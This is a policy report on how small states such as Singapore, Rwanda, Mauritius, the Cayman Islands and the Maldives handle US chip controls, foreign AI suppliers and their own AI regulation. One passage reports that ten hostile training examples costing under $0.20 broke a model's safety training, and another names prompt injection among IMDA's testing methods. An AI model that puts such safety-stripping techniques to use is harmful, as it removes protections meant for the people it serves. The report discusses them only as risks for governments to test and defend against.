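The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies in the top tier, including Ireland, Denmark, Finland, Norway and New Zealand, could have bought chips almost freely. The bottom tier included China and other countries under American arms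 embargoes. Most of the world, including Singapore, Rwanda, Mauritius and Estonia, was in the middle tier, where each country would have been limited to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips until the end of 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved operators.

The ceiling was far above what Rwanda or Mauritius was likely to buy, but it mattered to a data-centre hub like Singapore. The tiers also split the EU, with 10 members at the top and 17, including Estonia, in the middle. The EU could not change Estonia's lower standing in the American licensing system, even though Estonia had equal standing in the single market.

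The system never operated. Most companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025), but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster says that industry and American partners and allies had protested against it. BIS promised a replacement but did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country, even if the company's data centre is elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement on 31 May 2026. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a legal commentary, explains that the May 2025 decision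 suspended only the controls based on a chip's destination, not those based on the buyer's nationality.

A Chinese company could not buy advanced chips without a licence, but it could rent time on chips that somebody else had bought and installed in, say, Malaysia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. It is an interim final rule, so it has bound companies since 19 November 2026, although the agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

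Part of the rule applies in every country. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China or another embargoed country "significant" computing power. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is about 760 H100 chips, far fewer than in the clusters that train the most advanced models. Data centres that share work over a network are counted together. The duty also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after it has bought its chips. A data centre that served them before the rule appeared has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

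The rule also lists five countries, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, of which only Singapore is a small state. Advanced chips going to these countries now usually need a licence, even if the data centre will have no Chinese customers. The stated reason is that the countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up with buyers whom Washington wants to exclude. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the State Department or the National Security Adviser.

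Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this licence requirement if the exporter meets reporting conditions. Amazon can therefore bring chips into its Singapore data centres without a new licence, while a Singaporean competitor needs one. Singapore's parliament could not remove that disadvantage by law. If the rule lasts, it will probably raise the share of the region's computing power that American companies run, and so the number of data centres that the US government can influence through their operators.

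The rule also puts pressure on governments that do nothing, because BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. A small state with too few inspectors may struggle to show that it is not tolerating evasion.

The United States can also loosen its export controls on a country. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the United Arab Emirates from two restrictive country groups to a favoured one, which made more licence exceptions available for exports there (BIS, 2026). The UAE has only around 11 million people, so size alone does not determine how Washington treats a country. Its oil wealth and large investments probably gave it more to offer than most small states have.

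### Megaspeed and Singapore's reply

The rule appeared days after a scandal about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports the allegation that Megaspeed used regional subsidiaries to pass more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. The story drew worldwide attention in early November because a former Megaspeed executive had a personal relationship with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

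The allegation is unproven, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The company has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice is leading a criminal inquiry and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. According to Ang, Indonesian officials who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary found empty server racks, which suggests the chips were never installed there. Malaysia is checking whether another subsidiary re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

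Singapore was investigating before Washington wrote the rule. Its police and customs opened an inquiry into several companies in February 2025, and that June it let BIS inspect Megaspeed's goods and documents on site. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that the police later gave the former executive a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information and that Singapore barred her from returning. But *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help Singapore's own investigations despite repeated requests.

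Prime Minister Lawrence Wong replied on 17 November that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but will act against businesses that use Singapore to get round them and can help American officials check companies there. He also disputed the impression that large numbers of chips pass through the country. On 2025 figures, Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. Most of the chips that Nvidia books as Singapore sales go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. Wong thought Singapore could manage a fall in that trade, but he was more worried about the chips that companies and data centres in Singapore use themselves.

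The figures only partly support Singapore's case. A company can book a sale in Singapore for reasons unrelated to smuggling, such as the country's courts and banks. But if the hardware is elsewhere, Singaporean inspectors cannot easily check where it went. Singapore's legal reputation attracted these invoices, which left the country exposed when one customer came under suspicion.

On the day of Wong's remarks, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). As of 18 November, the talks had produced only an agreement to keep talking. Singapore may also be negotiating with the wrong agency, since BIS's press statement (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

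Data-centre companies in the region face a harder period. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warned that the crackdown could end the region's building boom. Since the rule allows licences and exempts American companies, it may affect which companies build data centres more than how much is built.

### What China offers

China's first offer is infrastructure, with Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese companies selling cloud services and running data centres abroad. Richardson and colleagues found eight countries where Chinese companies were the only known operators by investment value, and 26 where American companies were. The Chinese presence was strongest in Africa, including Ghana, Zambia and Senegal, and in Bangladesh. Only five countries had both, including two with small populations, Norway and Namibia. American companies had the larger share in Norway,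 while the investment in Namibia was evenly split.

As of 2024, Chinese companies had 1% of the AI projects outside China and almost none of the money. American export controls are part of the reason, because a Chinese operator needs a licence for advanced American chips even to install them in Namibia. A small state that chooses a Chinese cloud to avoid Washington's terms may therefore get a data centre that is good enough for storing government records but not for training models, unless Chinese chips can replace the American ones.

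Open-weight models are trained models that developers publish for anyone to download, run on their own machines and adapt. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that they are among the most practical routes to national AI for countries without advanced chips. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of them with specialised AI processors. A country outside that group can still run a small open-weight model on ordinary servers. Two well-known families, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, are Chinese.

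For a small state, an open-weight model has a clear legal advantage over a chatbot reached through the internet. No foreign company sees the questions officials type, and no government can order the developer to switch off a copy already on a server in Port Louis. But the state must then keep the model safe and watch for abuse itself. Gomes reports an experiment in which ten hostile training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. That experiment used a closed model's paid service, so closed models share this weakness, but their owners can monitor for abuse and block accounts.

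A downloaded model also retains its developer's choices. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4, an American model, described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, contrary to the South Korean government's position. This encouraged Korean efforts to build national models. A ministry that adopts a Chinese model should expect the same kind of problem on subjects that matter to the Chinese government. Retraining can change some of these answers, but only if someone has tested for them.

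Singapore shows how a small state can use a Chinese model without tying itself to a Chinese supplier. Its government funds SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia. Yew, Creasey and colleagues note that SEA-LION has outperformed leading corporate models on Indonesian languages. AI Singapore, the national programme that develops it, has built versions on American base models and, since late 2025, on the Chinese model Qwen. It can change the base model again, though each change takes engineering work that few small states have the staff to do.

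China's diplomatic offer is its new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A country can join and still run its hospitals on Microsoft's cloud, or use Chinese models such as Qwen without joining.

### Agreements between developers and small governments

Some small governments now deal directly with the companies that make the models. In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it would provide ChatGPT Edu, its version for schools and universities, to Estonian secondary schools, starting with the tenth and eleventh grades that September. It did so through AI Leap, a national programme funded by the state and private donors. In February 2026 Rwanda and Anthropic announced a three-year memorandum on health, education and public services, under which the company offered training, access to its Claude models and usage credits. In October 2026 Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore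 on technical exchanges with the country's AI safety, security and assurance institutions, Ng reports, and opened an office there. OpenAI had started an applied AI lab in Singapore in May.

The company contributes software, training and expert time, while the government's contribution is less visible. Estonia gave OpenAI a whole school system as a customer and a public example for other countries. Rwanda gave Anthropic a government partner in a region where it had few. Pupils who learn with one product may also keep using it as adults. This does not make the deals bad, since a small education ministry could not build a comparable tool, but a free or low-priced start is a poor guide to the price after several years of use.

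For all three countries, the public record consists mainly of announcements. To judge how dependent a government has become, an outsider would need to know the renewal price, what the company may do with pupils' or patients' data, and how much notice each side must give before leaving. These terms belong in contracts, because memoranda of understanding usually create no legal duties. A government that published its contracts in full would also help other small states, which could ask for the same terms in their own negotiations.

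Singapore's agreement is the most useful of the three for regulation because it covers how to test and secure models, the expertise that small states most lack. It gives Singapore better information, but no right to delay the release of Anthropic's models or to inspect them beforehand.

### Does the state still choose its own rules?

There is a good case that small states can regulate how AI is used even when they depend on American and Chinese suppliers. American chip controls determine who may buy or rent computing power, but they don't cover loan refusals, facial recognition or chatbots for children. Rwanda could ban face matching in the street without permission from the United States, China or Anthropic, and its courts could enforce the ban against local users. Small states can also choose between suppliers or combine them, as Namibia and Singapore have done. The terms of supply can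 also change in their favour, as they did for the UAE.

Yew, Creasey and colleagues use the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between "domestic sovereignty", a state's effective control inside its territory, and "Westphalian sovereignty", its ability to keep outside powers out of its decisions. The case above is mostly about domestic sovereignty. Dependence weakens Westphalian sovereignty, because a supplier's government can influence what other countries legislate about. On 12 November, days before BIS released its rule but with the Megaspeed allegations already in the news, Malaysia said that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to a Korean news report (박 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). If Malaysia passes the law, it will formally be Malaysia's own, but American worries about diverted chips will probably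 have helped to set its timing and subject.

Singapore still decides whether to admit American inspectors, but it could lose access to American chips if it refuses. Estonia, by contrast, must follow rules from Brussels but votes on them. Singapore's formal way to influence American chip rules is to submit public comments, as any company or private citizen can. In practice its ministers get meetings that a smaller or poorer state might not, but no treaty entitles them to a decision.

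The companies have responded to these worries by selling "sovereign" clouds, models and data centres. Yew, Creasey and colleagues object that this lets the sellers define sovereignty on their own terms. Keeping all of a cloud's data inside the country, for instance, deals with one kind of foreign access, but it does not stop the operator's home government from giving the operator orders, or Washington from refusing a licence for replacement chips. A buyer can test the label by asking what would still work if the supplier's government ordered the supplier to leave.

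Yew, Creasey and colleagues compare these deals with the concessions that gave American and British oil companies control over oil-producing land in the Middle East. They acknowledge that the oil was already there, whereas the AI companies bring the resource with them. This weakens a small state's bargaining position. Oil producers eventually nationalised their fields and kept a product that the world needed. A government that seized a foreign data centre would have chips that go out of date within a few years, and it would need an American licence to replace them.

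## Borrowing some rules and postponing the rest

Small states often endorse some international principles, pass a data-protection law modelled on Europe's, leave AI to existing regulators and postpone a general AI statute. Few copy the AI Act or ignore AI altogether. CIPIT's *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026), from a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes a similar mixture in larger countries. As of July 2026, Kenya and Rwanda had adopted national AI plans, Tanzania and Uganda were still writing theirs, and all four relied on constitutional rights and data-protection law. Kenya's Senate was considering an AI bill. Tanzania had chosen to begin with guidelines because AI use there was at an early stage.

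Some governments are selective rule-takers. They borrow the EU's rules on personal data, which have applied since 2018, but put off adopting its rules on AI, which the EU is still amending.

### The case for existing regulators

Most harmful uses of AI already fall under some regulator's authority. If a bank uses software to refuse a loan, its supervisor can still fine it or withdraw its licence. CIPIT argues that constitutional rights, data-protection duties and consumer law also continue to bind a company when it uses AI, so a general statute would partly repeat them. Existing law is weaker on decisions that nobody can explain, biased training data, the origin of datasets and who is to blame when an AI system contributes to harm. CIPIT recommends that governments change the law on these points only where they have clear evidence of a gap.

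A new AI authority would recruit from the same few lawyers and engineers as the bank supervisor and the data-protection office. Carl Mabuka, a columnist in Kigali, described in allAfrica's *From Policy to People* (2026) looking for someone to adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. Mabuka could name two people in the city, and neither had time left that year. This is one anecdote, and adapting a model takes different skills from auditing one. But *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation* (2026), a brief from the UN's development programme (UNDP), also found too few AI experts for the country's needs. Deasey-Weinstein thinks a separate AI regulator in the Cayman Islands would be "illogical at our scale".

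Statutes are also slow to pass. An official told the Kigali daily The New Times (*Rwanda set to integrate AI into ICT legal framework*) that the government proposed Rwanda's last information technology law in 2008 and got it approved in 2016. At that speed, an AI law started in 2018 would be passing now, with definitions written before ChatGPT. A regulator can reissue a guideline much faster.

The last step is literacy. According to Deasey-Weinstein, many small countries put AI education before regulation because rules can't protect anyone if nobody understands them. In allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, argues that the state should train people before it legislates, because a regulator who cannot interpret a risk assessment cannot judge whether a company has met its duties.

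*AI Governance for Small States*, an article about Armenia, makes the usual recommendation of "lighter, realistic, and enforceable" rules for particular sectors, together with sandboxes, which are trials of new products under a regulator's supervision. Enforceability matters most, because the case for this approach fails if the existing regulators never use their powers on AI, however sensible each step is.

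### What people lose while the state waits

People harmed by AI may have no legal remedy. Mugisha gives the example of imported cars with autonomous-driving hardware, which dealers in Rwanda already sell although nobody has certified the feature for Rwandan roads. If an owner switched it on and the car hit a pedestrian, Rwandan law would not make clear who was responsible. Ethical principles are soft law, so they would not entitle the pedestrian to compensation. Ordinary negligence law might, but the pedestrian would have to prove that a foreign manufacturer was at fault, using evidence that is hard to extract from its software. Data-protection law can help somebody whom an algorithm has refused a loan, but it offers little help with a physical injury.

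The state may also be unable to check what it buys. *South Asia's smallest states taught the biggest lessons in AI this year* (Shareef, 2026) argues that a government can have every legal power over AI and still have no means of inspecting the systems in its own offices. Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives, led the work on that country's digital identity system and found governance harder than connectivity. A ministry has some leverage as a customer, because it can refuse to sign unless the supplier hands over test results, keeps records of the system's decisions and lets an outsider examine them. But a small ministry may not be able to insist on these terms, especially when the supplier is offering the product free or cheaply, and public contracts don't cover the systems that private banks and employers buy.

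Delay can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. No country ever finishes becoming literate in AI, so "literacy first" sets no date for the law. CIPIT's test, which requires clear evidence of a gap, has a similar weakness, because a regulator that hasn't been told to look for AI cases will not collect that evidence. Regulators also learn partly by regulating, so a data-protection office that has investigated one credit-scoring system knows more about the next one than an office that has only attended workshops.

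Shareef's review of South Asia in 2026 supports both sides. Sri Lanka launched an AI framework for its universities in May, and Nepal's Supreme Court endorsed a policy that lets courts use AI but leaves the writing of judgments to judges. Broader national frameworks in Pakistan and Bangladesh made little progress that year. Narrow rules are evidently easier for an overstretched civil service to finish. But a university framework has a ministry or regulator behind it, while hiring software may not be any particular body's responsibility.

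Postponement is easier to defend when a government has set a date for its AI law, already has binding rules on personal data, and has told a named regulator to handle AI complaints in the meantime. Mauritius, Rwanda, the Cayman Islands and the Maldives meet these conditions to very different degrees.

### Mauritius

Mauritius has been better at planning than at building institutions. Its first AI strategy, published in November 2018, earlier than most countries', proposed a national AI council. Its latest strategy, launched in April 2026, also provides for an AI council, according to the business news site Today Africa.

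Mauritius already had useful law, however. The Data Protection Act 2017, in force since January 2018, follows the GDPR closely. It gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A Mauritian whose loan application was rejected by software can therefore complain to the Data Protection Office without waiting for an AI statute. The Act's penalties are weaker than the GDPR's. Its general maximum fine is 200,000 rupees, roughly $4,000, with the possibility of prison, while a GDPR fine can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

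The financial regulator has gone further in its own field. Rules that the Financial Services Commission issued in 2021 require a firm to have a specific licence to give financial advice through algorithms with little human involvement. This is the strongest example in favour of relying on existing regulators, because the commission knows the industry and can take away a licence that the firm needs. But the rules cover only advice, not a bank's credit scoring or an insurer's pricing.

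For everything else Mauritius has the FAIR Guidelines of April 2026, named for fairness, accountability, inclusiveness and integrity. Today Africa describes them as applying to any AI system that affects people in Mauritius, whoever built it. High-risk systems in fintech and gaming should be audited for bias, and foreign providers should name a local representative responsible for the results. The site calls these standards "enforceable" but also says they are non-binding and carry no penalties, and only the second description is accurate so far. A foreign provider that named no representative would break no law, although it might lose a government contract if ministries write the guidelines into their purchasing rules, as the government intends.

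The minister for information technology, Avinash Ramtohul, has since said that he is consulting the attorney general on an AI law by 2027, according to allAfrica's *Intelligence artificielle* (2 July 2026). He was answering the member of parliament Manoj Seeburn, who had asked about safeguards against deepfakes, disinformation, invasions of privacy and identity theft. Ramtohul also cited the FAIR principles, public awareness campaigns and compliance training for staff. The FAIR principles match those of the African Union and two regional blocs, so Mauritius is borrowing from Africa as well as from Europe. It is also borrowing experts through a partnership with the Indian government.

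Most of the money goes to skills. The 2026–27 budget treats AI as a pillar of economic growth and pays for training 50,000 people, about 4% of the population, as allAfrica's *IA* (2026) reports. The trainees include 25,000 professionals and entrepreneurs, 12,000 Grade 9 pupils, 8,000 teachers and 5,000 civil servants. The budget also supports start-ups and cloud services, and the government hopes to sell digital services to southern Africa and the Indian Ocean. This is a reasonable economic programme, but it is only loosely connected to the argument that literacy should come before regulation, because teaching teenagers to use AI will not help the Data Protection Office examine a credit-scoring model.

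Meanwhile the state is adopting AI itself. In *We cannot purchase our way into becoming an AI nation* (Mauritius Times, 2026), an interview published on 31 August, Ramtohul described a planned virtual assistant called DIVA that would deal with citizens around the clock. He proposed judging the government's success by whether technology had made people's dealings with the state "easier, faster and more transparent". A system could pass that test and still wrongly refuse someone a pension, as long as it did so quickly and gave an explanation. The government's AI Unit is there to carry out the strategy, and Ramtohul did not describe it as a place to take complaints.

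### Does an offshore financial centre sell trust or lightness?

There is little sign that Mauritius is using its light approach to AI regulation to attract foreign business, although it earns part of its living as a legal home for foreign investment funds and companies. The government has not exempted AI companies from duties that other companies bear, and its financial regulator added a licence requirement where none had existed. Ramtohul writes that the country must compete on trust, skills and agility. Today Africa similarly interprets the strategy as a bet that trust can be a competitive advantage for an economy too small to compete on scale.

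Mauritius has a recent reason to mean it. In February 2020 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, put the country on its "grey list" for weak controls, and the EU added it to its own list of high-risk jurisdictions. Banks had to make additional checks on transactions with Mauritius, which raised the cost of the financial services it was selling. Mauritius got off the grey list in October 2021, after reforms. The Cayman Islands were on the same list from 2021 to 2023. Governments whose financial sectors have suffered from a reputation for lax controls are unlikely to want the same reputation in AI.

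But Mauritius also offers tax credits and grants for AI, its guidelines are voluntary, and its fines for misusing personal data are small. For now, it markets itself as trustworthy while keeping regulation fairly light. The 2027 law will show whether the government values trust or light regulation more, especially if foreign firms lobby against the local representative requirement.

### Rwanda

*The National AI Policy* (2023), from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, makes 14 recommendations in six priority areas. Mugisha claims that skills take up about 70% of its substance and that this was deliberate, to build regulators' competence before writing rules. The policy's text supports a weaker claim. Skills are the subject of four of the 14 recommendations and 21 of the 73 numbered activities (29%) in the summary of the implementation plan. Adding the workshops and training sessions in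 the other five areas brings the share to roughly 40%.

Regulators are not the main beneficiaries either. The 21 activities cover schools, universities, apprenticeships, tax relief for employers who train their staff, visas for skilled foreigners and a public awareness campaign. Training for regulators falls under the public-sector area and consists mainly of one capacity-building programme. In April 2026, nearly three years into the plan, UNDP still described AI literacy among Rwanda's policymakers and regulators as "emerging".

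The plan also includes purchasing guidelines for AI and training for procurement staff, which are the right response to uninspected systems. The Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority wrote the country's ethical guidelines on AI and is supposed to revise them every three years. None of the plan's 73 activities, which run to 2028, is to draft an AI law.

Rwanda's binding rules come from its data-protection law of October 2021, which companies have had to follow in full since October 2023. Organisations that handle personal data, including foreign ones that hold data on people in Rwanda, must register with the National Cyber Security Authority, which enforces the law. They also need its authorisation to store that data abroad. This last rule may be Rwanda's most powerful tool for governing imported AI. A hospital that wants to send patients' records to a model on a foreign server must ask the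 authority first, and the authority can attach conditions. It is unclear whether it does so. As of July 2026, CIPIT had found no published evidence of how well Rwanda's AI framework as a whole was working.

Rwandan officials have talked about AI legislation since at least June 2024, when Victor Muvunyi, a technologist at the ministry, described the 2023 policy as setting the stage for specific AI regulations, in an article that allAfrica carried. The official who recalled the eight-year delay to the last technology law said that its successor would cover AI and that a task force would speed up the drafting. Mugisha was calling for an AI statute in November, and as of July 2026 Rwanda still had none.

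Instead, Rwanda's Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency on 8 June 2026. The minister Paula Ingabire explained in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency* that it was needed because no existing body had "a single mandate to drive AI transformation". The mandate includes ethics and safety, but Ingabire mostly described infrastructure, talent, investment and getting AI projects into use. Mugisha doubts that the agency will be able to compel anyone to comply. Even if it can, an agency whose success depends on spreading AI will be reluctant to stop a project. It would be better to leave enforcement with the cyber security authority and have the new agency lend it engineers.

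The government's wider aim is economic. *A Market, Not a Participant* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva offered tests for whether a country takes part in the AI economy or only serves as a market for it. A country can move from market to participant without giving patients or borrowers any new protection, and Rwanda's policy is much more specific about participation than about protection.

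### The Cayman Islands

The Cayman Islands have by far the fewest people of the four, which gives them the strongest practical reason not to create an AI regulator. The two bodies that would take on AI duties under the islands' plan already have relevant powers. The Monetary Authority, which supervises banks and funds, can ask a licensed firm how it controls the risks of any software it uses. The Ombudsman enforces the islands' data-protection law, in force since 2019, and can impose penalties under it of up to 250,000 Cayman dollars (about $300,000), far above the Mauritian maximum. It also investigates complaints against the government, so it could take up a resident's complaint about unfair treatment involving AI by a public body.

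That division suits an economy built on finance, but it leaves out harms that don't involve a licensed financial firm, personal data or a public body. If a warehouse robot injured a worker, neither office would be an obvious place to complain. Deasey-Weinstein's article names no regulator for such cases.

This was also still only a plan in 2026. Deasey-Weinstein said the islands were "looking to embed" AI governance in the two bodies, which is well short of a law or a formal instruction. The next step would be to train the staff, and Deasey-Weinstein has built a network of advisers to help, including Malta's national AI coordinator, the leadership of AI Singapore, the Isle of Man's digital team and a former chief technology officer of the British government. Small jurisdictions can get more help from each other than from Brussels, since Malta and the Isle of Man have had to solve the same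 staffing problem. Advisers cannot investigate complaints, however, so the islands will need at least a few people of their own who can.

### The Maldives, a bill that has not arrived

The Maldives, with about half a million people, shows how an announced AI law can slip. On 20 April 2026 President Mohamed Muizzu promised to send parliament a bill to regulate AI, according to Maldives Independent's *Muizzu concessions, judicial administration and murder conviction* (2026). MV+'s *President Muizzu Announces New AI Law* (2026) reported that it would be submitted with three other bills, on digital transformation, digital identity and cybersecurity.

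Sixteen days later the attorney general listed the government's planned legislation. *Government Preparing 12 Bills for Parliament, Attorney General Says* (MV+, 2026) includes the three digital bills and a bill on personal data, but no AI bill. The government submitted the digital transformation and digital identity bills on 15 June, and parliament sent them to committee (Shaaleen, *Parliament sends Maldives 2.0 and Digital Identity bills for committee review*, 2026). Shareef searched parliament's public list for the AI bill on 6 December and did not find it.

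The government's priorities clearly help explain the AI bill's delay. On 9 November it sent parliament four substantial bills, on a property development, executions by hanging, immigration and defamation, according to Naish (2026), in *Holiday homes, Israeli bans, libel suits and the noose*. The bills on executions and immigration had been on the attorney general's list in May. The other two do not appear in the report of that list, yet they overtook the AI bill. Limited drafting capacity may also be part of the explanation, since writing an AI law takes some expertise that a defamation law does not.

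Unlike Mauritius, Rwanda and the Cayman Islands, the Maldives was postponing both an AI law and a general data-protection law. A delay of seven and a half months is tolerable for an AI law, and passing a data-protection law first would be sensible, but as of May 2026 the personal-data bill was still only planned. A Maldivian whom an algorithm treated unfairly had neither law to rely on.

Meanwhile, the government was choosing AI projects. In May a state-owned company and the Bank of Maldives held a seven-day public vote on which of 23 government uses of AI, proposed by five institutions, to build first. The vote counted for 30% of the score, and an expert jury and a live audience decided the rest. Few governments consult citizens on such choices, but Shareef could find neither the final results nor any public account of which systems had since gone into service. People also still need a way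 to complain about a system once it is in use, even if they were consulted before it was built.

### The four compared

The table gives the position as of early December 2026, or the latest date for which there is evidence.

| | Source of rules | Legal force | Enforcer | Evidence of use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | GDPR-style data law, its own rules on algorithmic financial advice, FAIR principles in line with African frameworks | Data law and financial rules binding; FAIR voluntary; AI law planned for 2027 | Data Protection Office and Financial Services Commission; nobody for FAIR | Government survey of businesses launched in August 2026 |
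| Rwanda | Data law of 2021, ethical guidelines, policy of 2023 | Data law binding; guidelines and policy voluntary; no AI law | National Cyber Security Authority for data; nobody for the guidelines | Practical effect not yet evidenced (CIPIT, July 2026) |
| Cayman Islands | Data and financial law | Existing law binding; AI duties only planned | Ombudsman and Monetary Authority | None for the AI duties, which are not yet in place |
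| Maldives | International declarations; an announced AI bill | Declarations voluntary; no AI bill before parliament | None for AI | Public vote on 23 proposed government uses |

The last column is the weakest for all four. *Mauritius Launches Business AI Adoption and Governance Survey* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a survey of how firms adopt and manage AI. The survey will fill part of the column, but it asks businesses, not the people their systems affect. Complaints would be better evidence and would cost little to collect. A data-protection office could add a box to its complaint form asking whether a machine made the decision, and publish the total each year. If the number rose and the office kept finding that it had no power to act, the government would have the proof of a gap that CIPIT wants before anybody writes a new law.

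## Rule-making by one small state, Singapore

Singapore writes some of its own AI rules and tries to get other countries to use them, while Mauritius, Rwanda and the Cayman Islands mostly borrow theirs. With about six million people, Singapore's market is too small to spread its rules the way the EU does, so it offers rules that cost almost nothing to adopt. The texts and testing tools are free, companies aren't fined for ignoring the rules, and the regulator, IMDA, matches them to standards that companies already follow elsewhere.

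### The model frameworks

IMDA launched its first Model AI Governance Framework at the World Economic Forum in January 2019 and revised it a year later. The framework is a guide for companies that use AI, and covers responsibility inside the company, human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with customers. IMDA asks companies to set the level of human involvement by estimating how likely a wrong decision is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. A shop can let software recommend shoes on its own because a bad suggestion does little harm, but a hospital that uses software to suggest diagnoses should leave the decision to a doctor.

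Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, call this approach "quasi-regulation", meaning that the government influences companies without making formal rules. They interpret the 2019 launch partly as a way to advertise to companies that Singapore was open for business but would insist on some minimum standards.

IMDA published a second framework, on generative AI, in May 2024. It covers nine subjects, including testing, security, incident reporting and ways to trace where content came from, and it applies to companies that build models as well as those that use them. Some of the advice is incomplete. For example, IMDA recommends that companies report serious incidents above a certain threshold, but Schwab and colleagues point out that it has not set one.

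The newest framework, from January 2026, covers AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers. Under IMDA's advice, the company would first limit what the agent can access, perhaps letting it read invoices but not change suppliers' bank details. It would then name the people responsible and decide which payments need human approval. IMDA warns that people who approve a machine's requests all day tend to stop checking them, so the company should also test whether its approvers still catch mistakes. After launch, the company would monitor the agent and tell staff what the agent can and cannot do.

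### One test from input to report

Companies can use AI Verify to do the testing that the frameworks call for. IMDA released this toolkit as a pilot in 2022. In 2023 it published the code and set up a foundation to maintain it. A company uses the toolkit to check a system against 11 principles. The software can test the model directly for fairness, robustness and explainability. For principles such as accountability, the company answers questions about its procedures and records its evidence.

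A hypothetical bank in Manila wants to know whether its loan model treats women and men alike. It installs AI Verify on its own computers, so neither the model nor customer data has to leave the building. The bank loads the model and a file of past borrowers, selects the column that records whether each person repaid, and marks sex as the characteristic to compare.

The bank must then choose a measure of fairness. A model usually cannot satisfy every measure at once, so the toolkit includes a series of questions to help the bank choose. A bank that worries about turning away good customers might choose the false negative rate, which here is the share of repaying borrowers whom the model would have refused.

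The software runs the model on every borrower in the file. If 400 women and 400 men repaid, and the model would have refused 80 of those women and 40 of those men, the false negative rate is 20% for women and 10% for men. The report shows both rates and the bank's answers about its procedures.

AI Verify does not set a pass mark, and IMDA does not issue a certificate. The bank decides whether a gap of ten percentage points is acceptable and whether anyone outside sees the report. The test also leaves out people the bank refused in the past, including any women it refused unfairly, because the bank cannot know whether they would have repaid.

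Chatbots are harder to test because a question can have many acceptable answers. IMDA's tools for testing them include a 2026 starter kit for applications built on large language models. Schwab and colleagues found that IMDA's testing guides include methods for deliberately attacking a system, such as "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

### Fitting into other people's standards

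A company that sells in several countries has little reason to run a Singaporean test on top of everyone else's, so IMDA publishes mappings, or "crosswalks". In October 2023 it and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a joint mapping between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The mapping lists which items in one document correspond to items in the other. A company that has already documented a system's purpose and risks for NIST's framework can reuse that work for AI Verify. A later mapping does the same for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation.

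These mappings do not amount to mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's tests as equivalent to its own. The NIST framework is voluntary, so no American regulator has to accept an AI Verify report, and none has promised to.

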